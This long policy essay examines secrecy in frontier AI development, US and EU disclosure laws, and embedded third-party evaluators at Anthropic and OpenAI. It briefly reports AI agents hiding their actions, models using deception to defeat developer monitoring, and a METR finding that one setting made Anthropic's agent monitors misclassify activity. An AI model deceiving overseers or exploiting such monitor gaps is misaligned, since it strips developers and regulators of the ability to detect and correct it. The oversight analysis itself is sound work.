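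Some of this secrecy was well justified, because a public debate would have alerted Germany. But Kokotajlo notes that officials also hid the project from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. That reason does badly on Kant's test, because the officials were avoiding a decision that belonged to Congress. Through his spies, Stalin knew more about the project than most American legislators did.

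Secrecy also limited the debate over how to use the bomb. In July 1945 about 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition urging Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly announced surrender terms. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Within days of the bombing, the government published a technical history of the project, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

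The table compares the project with two imaginary AI projects. One company hides its model's existence. The other announces its model and the model's general abilities but conceals the weights, training methods and any dangerous details.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | AI project whose existence is secret | AI project known to exist but closed in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised rules | The president approved it, but under no public rule | A law might permit it, but the public couldn't tell whether the company was obeying | Possible, if a law defines what the company may conceal |
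| Known existence | No | No | Yes |
| Limited duration | In effect, until the bomb was used | As long as the leaders choose | Possible, and outsiders can see whether a deadline has passed |
| Review | A few officials and congressional leaders | Only by people the leaders decide to tell | Possible, and reviewers can complain publicly if the company shuts them out |
| Later disclosure | Began in August 1945 | Doubtful, since the group may become able to prevent it | Possible, because outsiders know which records to request |

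The Manhattan Project clearly meets only the condition of later disclosure. In Mokrosinska's terms, the war may have vindicated its secrecy without making it legitimate. A hidden AI project would have a weaker excuse in peacetime, and competition between companies has no obvious end, as a war does with victory. Such a project would also be harder to bring back under control, because a sufficiently capable AI could monitor employees for leaks and advise its owners on how to avoid prosecution, which an atomic bomb can't do.

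The announced project does not pass automatically, since a company that revealed its model and then refused all further questions would meet only one of the five conditions. Announcing the model matters because it lets other people insist on the other four.

A company can't usefully announce every experimental model, so the rules would need a threshold. Kokotajlo proposes that companies start publishing their internal test results once their models reach a certain score on agreed tests. He also wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. A promise is weaker than a law, but employees could point to it if their company broke it.

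Even a well-drafted national law authorising a closed project would leave out most of the people affected. Congress represents Americans, but a dangerous model or a sudden shift of power could affect people in every country. John Stuart Mill thought that people should vote openly because they should answer to those who had no vote, such as women in his time. By the same reasoning, a government that permits a closed project owes foreigners some explanation. If it disclosed that the project existed and why it was secret, other governments could at least object.

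### Does a private company owe the public an account?

A company might reply that these arguments apply only to governments. People don't normally have a right to inspect a carmaker's prototypes, and anyone who distrusts the carmaker can refuse to buy its cars. The usual "right to know" is a right against a government, as Mokrosinska defines it in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). Citizens delegate power to officials, who must therefore explain how they use it. Citizens have not delegated power to AI companies, whose shareholders and staff have legitimate interests in their trade secrets.

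This is a good reason to let companies keep their training methods, but it doesn't cover risks to outsiders. A person who never buys the product can still suffer if the model escapes or somebody steals it. American law already regulates some dangerous things long before anyone sells them, as Stix and colleagues found when they reviewed other industries:

| Unreleased product | What US law requires |
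|---|---|
| Certain dangerous germs and toxins | Government registration before anyone may possess or use them, with plans for security, biosafety and accidents |
| New chemicals, in small amounts for research only | An assessment of known health risks, and a warning to people who may be exposed |
| New chemicals, in trial sales | Evidence that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and stated limits on the amount and the number of people exposed |
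| New pesticides, in trials | A permit, which requires the results of appropriate earlier tests |

These rules show that outsiders can have a legitimate interest in an unreleased product. They give weaker support for telling the general public, because companies mostly report to an agency or to the people directly exposed. Small-scale chemical research doesn't even require a notice to the environmental regulator. If risk were the only concern, a company could argue that it should report only to inspectors.

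The argument about power requires more than a confidential report to a few officials, because the company and those officials might rule together. The public would need to know that the project existed, roughly what it could do and who was supervising it. This argument is strongest against a company whose AI gives it abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons, and hardly applies to one with an unreleased photo editor. Publishing these facts would still hurt the company somewhat, since rivals would learn how far ahead it was, but they would not learn how to build the AI.

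### What if an informed public chooses badly?

People who learned about a powerful secret model might panic, demand a ban on useful research or urge their government to race harder, as Americans did after Sputnik. Voters may also misunderstand the technology, and companies can try to mislead them.

Luban argued that the public's judgment should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise decide. A secret project leaves the choice to executives and officials, so its defenders have to show that these people would judge better than the public, not just that the public is often wrong. AI executives reached their positions largely through skill at research, management or raising money. They know more than most voters about what a model can do, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much risk other people should accept, and they have far more to gain from taking that risk.

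Mill thought publicity was useful even when the public was ignorant. People who know they will have to defend a decision are more likely to work out a defence before they act, and they may abandon plans they can't defend. But the evidence on how publicity affects arguments is mixed. The political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. In research on central banks, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that experts became less willing to voice disagreement when their discussions would be published.

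These findings are a reason to keep some meetings private. An engineer may speak more frankly about a model's faults if no journalist is listening. James Madison said that secrecy had helped the delegates who drafted the American constitution change their minds, because none of them had committed to a position in public. But the finished constitution was published, and the states debated it before ratifying it. An AI company could likewise hold its safety discussions in private, then publish its decision and reasons before it acts.

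The public would not have to vote on every model. Legislators could set the rules for closed periods, experts could apply them, and voters could replace the legislators if the rules worked badly. Some public choices would still be mistaken, and a reckless demand to go faster could do irreversible harm. Still, voters can usually correct an overcautious rule at the next election, but may be unable to undo a secret decision that puts a small group permanently in charge.

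## What laws and proposed laws require developers to disclose

Legislatures can set terms for a closed period only if someone has to report it. California, New York and the European Union have adopted disclosure rules for developers of frontier models, and six American companies have signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Most of the public disclosures are due only when a developer offers a model to outsiders. While a developer is using a model internally, the two state laws require confidential reports to a government office, and it is disputed whether the European rules require anything.

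The table compares the four. "Operations" are the individual calculations that computers perform while training a model.

| Rule | Developers covered | What they disclose | To whom | When | Does it reach a model used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, report on each released model, summaries of risk from internal use, serious incidents | The public for the framework and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Model reports at release, summaries about every three months, incidents within 15 days | Yes, confidentially |
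| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same, plus the company's owners and contacts | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Yes, confidentially |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, training-data summary, risk assessments, serious incidents | The public for the data summary; business customers and the EU's AI Office for the rest | Mostly at release | Disputed |
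| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | Six signatories | Findings of internal checks and outside audits | The company's board | During training and deployment | Yes, but nothing has to leave the company |

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evades control.

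Several parts of the framework concern models that nobody outside the company can use. The company must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it deals with a model that might get around oversight.

A separate transparency report on each model is due only when the company deploys it. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's "early access customers" were testing Mythos before the leak in March 2026. Whether this counted as deployment is arguable, because they could have been mainly using the model or mainly evaluating it.

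Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The Act doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a company could apparently describe the risks of its internal models as a group without naming any of them or reporting their capabilities.

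The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

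A thief could therefore copy the weights of a company's best model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not have qualified under the first three headings either. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their actions, but the company could have disputed whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to count. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

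Whistleblowers might fill some of these gaps. The Act bars developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

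The Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices something alarming may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a violation. The Act also does not protect anyone for talking to journalists, which is how much of the public learned about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

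SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a developer working on a secret government project could be exempt from some of its duties.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, but pressure from the technology industry weakened the final text, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

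The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53 almost word for word, including its definition of an incident, but the differences matter for closed periods. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. It needs the state office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The office may also pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's law provides for forwarding only incident and whistleblower reports.

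Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so the requirement applies before a model exists. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. It doesn't have to describe any particular model. But a state office can decide what else the statement must contain, and can consider further reporting or publication rules. New York's officials could therefore ask for more information about secret models without a new law.

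The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give business customers the information to build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of California's and applies regardless of the provider's revenue. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

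The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a "Model Report" around the time they put a systemic-risk model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. The AI Office can therefore get a history of a closed period, but only if the period ends in a release.

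The Code's incident rules are broader than those of the two states. A signatory should send a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been injured. Such breaches include the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

### Does the EU Act bind a model that never goes on the market?

On one reading of the EU AI Act, a company that keeps a model for its own research has no duties to the AI Office, because it hasn't supplied the model to anyone. The Act's duties fall on a "provider", defined as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point.

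The argument for coverage relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes", but only if these processes are not essential to providing a product or service to other people and do not affect anyone's rights. A model that fails either condition would seem to be covered, and the Commission takes this view in its guidelines of July 2025. For example, a company that used a secret model to write the training data for a chatbot it sells in France would have trouble arguing that the secret model was not essential to the chatbot.

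Supporters of coverage can also cite the duty to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which a company can know before training ends. But both duties apply to providers, so whether they apply here still depends on the definition of "provider". Recitals and guidelines can explain the articles but can't add duties to them, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

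The companies' reading fits the text better if a model only does research, and the Commission's fits better if the model does part of the work behind a product on sale. AI-driven AI research is hard to classify because its purpose is a future product that is not yet on sale. A company planning a long closed period could reasonably expect to win this argument, but it would risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

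### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, "super intelligence" refers to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised four layers of control: they would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee everything (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

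Because the promises cover training, they apply even to models a company never releases. But the reports go to the company's own directors, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to show them to the public or a regulator. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms in much the same way.

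The Accord itself set no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

An earlier executive order, signed in June, encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The 30 days are counted back from the release date, so the period has no starting point if a company never plans to release its model. Some lawyers regard the arrangement as licensing in practice. The government did not publish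 the framework for these reviews, and in a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies urged Trump to release it.

### Federal proposals

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, when Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state requirements in force, including SB 53's requirement to report on internal use.

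- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would deal with the new regulator and its evaluations, but would not have to meet a fixed level of safety.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its approval requirement would not affect a company that keeps the model to itself.
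- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Of the three, it would reach internal models most directly. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so if the president signed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

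In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a more specific plan, which would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). It aims to give Washington a closer look at this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. The plan was still a proposal on 26 October. It covers the use of a secret model that most affects its successors, which is helping to develop them. A law that requires disclosure only at release provides no information about this use until the work is finished.

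Amodei's five-part proposal of 30 November is broader, but it is not a bill, and he describes it as an early outline. He notes that Anthropic has long supported required risk assessments for "commercially released models". Those assessments would not help with an unreleased model, so the outline depends on other elements, such as the waiting period and embedded evaluators, to cover closed periods.

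Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also opposes weakening liability, so a company that filed all its reports could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but would accept federal rules that override state law on more ordinary matters, such as deepfakes and content labels.

### A secret model from January to December

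Suppose a company trains a model in January 2027, finishes on the 31st, uses it for AI research until December and never releases it. The company has $2 billion in revenue and staff in California and New York. It signed the White House Accord and sells older models in Europe. The new model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is above every threshold.

| Date | Who must be told | What they learn |
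|---|---|---|
| Before training | New York's office | The company's identity, main owners and contacts |
| Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, if the Act applies to the model | That the model meets the systemic-risk threshold |
| 31 January, when training ends | Nobody | |
| About every three months | The California and New York offices | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
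| Throughout the year | The company's auditors and board committee, under the Accord | Whether the controls work |
| After a serious incident | New York within 72 hours, California within 15 days, and the EU's AI Office if the Act applies | What happened, and in the states whether internal use was involved |
| January 2028 | The public, through annual reports from both states | Anonymised totals of any serious incidents |

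The company would never have to tell the public that the model exists. The framework on its website would describe how it handles internal risk in general, and it would publish no model report because it never deployed the model. Two state offices would have some idea of the danger, but perhaps not of the model's abilities or its role in building the next one.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would add nothing to this timeline. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the company could see the model, though probably not before mid-2028. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the federal government would learn about the months of research. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would stop the company from using the model to improve its successors until between 1 April and 1 May, and embedded evaluators could check whether the company complied.

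Small changes to the example would change the answers. If the model also wrote training data for a chatbot on sale in Europe, the Commission would have a much stronger claim to be told about it. If the company moved all the work out of New York, the RAISE Act would no longer apply to it. If its revenue were only $400 million, it would no longer have to give either state the summaries.

### Objections and replies

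The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry association opposed it unless legislators amended it. These positions are listed in a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025), which notes that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

Developers worry that disclosure will give away trade secrets. Both states let them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Rivals and the public would therefore both learn very little. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January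 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Since only a handful of companies are large enough to report on, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

The security objection is stronger. An office that holds risk reports from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies, and a report that a model can evade a particular monitor might help an attacker. California's legislators accepted part of this argument. They wrote into the Act that such reports could threaten public safety if made public, and they limited access to staff with a specific need to know. However, a summary is far less valuable to a thief than the model's weights, which the company has to protect anyway. The security risks are good reasons to keep the reports short and confidential, but not to withhold them from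 the government.

To limit the cost to small firms, both states put most duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. University researchers and ordinary start-ups have no duties unless they train a frontier model. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, especially for a company that plans a long closed period. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If it trained a frontier model before it had large revenues, neither state would require it to provide a safety framework or summaries of internal use. It would have to report serious incidents, but the penalties for not reporting them apply only to large developers. Legislators could fix this by counting money spent on training as well as revenue.

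In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Rules that begin at release would miss the dangers that METR identified in internal use. Some developers would rather keep regulators away from internal research altogether. A fair objection to Toh's position is that reports on every experimental model would bury the important ones. SB 53 already contains a possible filter, because it expects companies to review the risks before using a model extensively. A reporting duty could start at the same point.

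The most damaging objection is that these laws encourage paper compliance. A company writes its own framework and can be punished for breaking it, which gives it a reason to write a vague one. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The state fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion.

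Written disclosure requirements have some force. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and employees and prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with its written framework. But neither law requires anyone to check the company's account of a secret model against the model itself.

New York legislators have proposed remedies for this. One bill, which had been in committee since 15 May according to LegiList's *S 10456*, would have the state set minimum standards for the frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. Another New York State Senate proposal would bring in outside verifiers and give them the materials they need for an assessment. A developer could not make the verifiers' pay depend on the result. Until 2029, it could still choose its own verifier, provided the verifier had no financial stake in the company.

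## Disclosure to inspectors instead of to the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily begun to let outsiders check their claims about secret models against internal evidence, though neither state law requires this. Under this compromise, development stays closed to the public and rivals, while trusted inspectors examine the company from the inside and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic gave its reasons for disclosing some information to evaluators instead of the public in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable, but some information about its safety work would help criminals, and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. This works only if evaluators see enough to reach the right conclusions and are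 free to publish them, and if readers have grounds to believe what they publish.

### Bank examiners and structured access

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. In the United States, federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs, and at the largest banks some work on site all year. They read loan files, question staff and keep most of their findings confidential, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank. Depositors don't see the files, but they know that someone with no stake in the bank has read them.

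Current inspection arrangements in AI are weaker than bank supervision. A national bank can't refuse an examination or choose its examiner, and it pays for supervision through compulsory fees. The examiner's agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to give the company orders.

Even examiners with these powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings from the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Because the findings were confidential, depositors couldn't act on them, and outsiders couldn't ask the examiners why they hadn't done more.

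AI developers had already tried a more limited form of controlled access. In 2022 Toby Shevlane used the term *structured access* for keeping a model on the developer's own computers and letting other people use it under supervision. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 this way since 2020. Researchers can test such a model, and the developer can cut off anyone who misuses it.

An outsider who can only send questions to a model learns little about what the company does with it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR found a single setting that, when changed, made the system misclassify the agents' activity, leaving that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's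 infrastructure.

### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun doing this for six METR staff. They have company computers and desks, and can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

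OpenAI named four groups of assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. One purpose of a delay is to give the company time to fix what the assessors find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stated this principle in September.

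| Evaluator | Scope | What it may publish | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Continuing assessment of risk, by six people | Its own risk assessments | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, including questions it could not answer | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
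| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | Its own findings | METR sets its priorities only within the chosen run and agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults; six weeks from early December | A report on released models only | OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions |

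Evaluators receive no fee for most of this work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment either, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI also supplies Apollo with tools and computing power.

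In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role seemed closer to contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

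By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo can't look for subversion across training, tests and internal use, as it announced it would in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had insisted in advance on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so at least OpenAI can't present an incomplete inspection as a clean result.

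Under Transluce's agreement, its staff will study at least one model that only OpenAI can use, but they may not publish any results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and the public will see only those about models that OpenAI has already released.

### METR's test of the compromise

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what inspectors can tell the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced employee-like access. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave them more than they had expected but could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for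 or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

METR had more control over this November text than over some earlier work. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 tests, published on 1 September, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final version. For the November text, METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic decided which non-public evidence readers could see.

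METR could therefore tell the public that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

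Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because an exact account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to any competitor. But the same reason will justify more redactions as the danger grows, because the techniques that accelerate research most are also the ones rivals would most like to copy.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. To show readers where the gaps were, it also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

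Much of the evidence hidden from readers had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. METR's team was not unanimous about the main estimate. An honest summary of clear evidence would be nearly as good as the original, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and they can't do so without seeing it. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second group with the same access could write a separate report, so that readers could at least see whether the two teams drew the same conclusion.

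### Checking the company's own account

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic also considered an overall figure above two plausible.

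METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR suggested that calling the speed-up roughly twofold would have been more informative than calling it less than twofold.

The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and only someone who had both versions could have noticed the problem.

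METR (2026) had also found weaknesses in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It objected that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence in any case. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

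These reviews suggest that a company can describe its evidence too favourably even when its conclusion is sound. METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so the reviews don't imply that Anthropic concealed an imminent catastrophe. Two reports from one developer are a small sample, but Anthropic is unusually willing to be checked, and nobody can make this comparison for a company that shows its private figures to no one.

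Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood on 15 July, but METR's review did not appear until 5 November, 113 days later. In that time, a company could have completed a 90-day waiting period and started using a new model to develop its successor.

### Reports, fingerprints, whistleblowers and delays

Inspectors are one of several ways to disclose part of a secret. The others reveal different things.

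| Method | What outsiders can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to a government office | The company's own account of the risk | Anything the company omits or describes too favourably |
| Fingerprint of each model filed with an auditor | That a particular version existed by a certain date | The model's abilities, and any model the company never files |
| Protected whistleblower | Facts the company did not choose to disclose | Problems that no employee notices or dares to report |
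| Delayed publication | The full evidence, eventually | The chance to influence the decision |

An inspector inside the company can check a confidential report against internal records, or recompute the fingerprint of a running model to see whether it matches one on file. Delayed publication can let outsiders check the inspector's work. If Anthropic's redactions expired after a year, outside researchers could read the evidence in November 2027 and judge whether METR had interpreted it well.

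Much of what the public knows about closed periods comes from employees, such as those who spoke to Axios, but speaking out can cost them money. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. After the story appeared, OpenAI said it would not enforce such terms.

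The following month, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

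An embedded evaluator could be the independent organisation they had in mind. An engineer who doubted a safety test could tell an inspector in the same building instead of taking documents to a journalist. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo makes this difficult. NPR reports that if employees whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approach Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Employees who fear management will probably not approach the team.

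Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction is easier to defend, because it keeps rumours out of a technical report. Apollo may also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so the company can't suppress a claim in secret.

### Four objections

An outside evaluator may depend on the company it evaluates. It may not be invited back if it writes a harsh report, and even if it isn't paid, it may need the access for its research and reputation. METR's criticism of Anthropic is a good sign, but a company can choose its evaluators, and another might be gentler. *Embedded Assessments* mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it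 when the findings were worst.

Banking suggests a better arrangement. A law could give inspectors a right of entry, have a regulator assign them, and fund their pay through compulsory fees on all large developers. It could also require inspectors to wait before taking a job at a company they had examined, as some senior American bank examiners must for a year.

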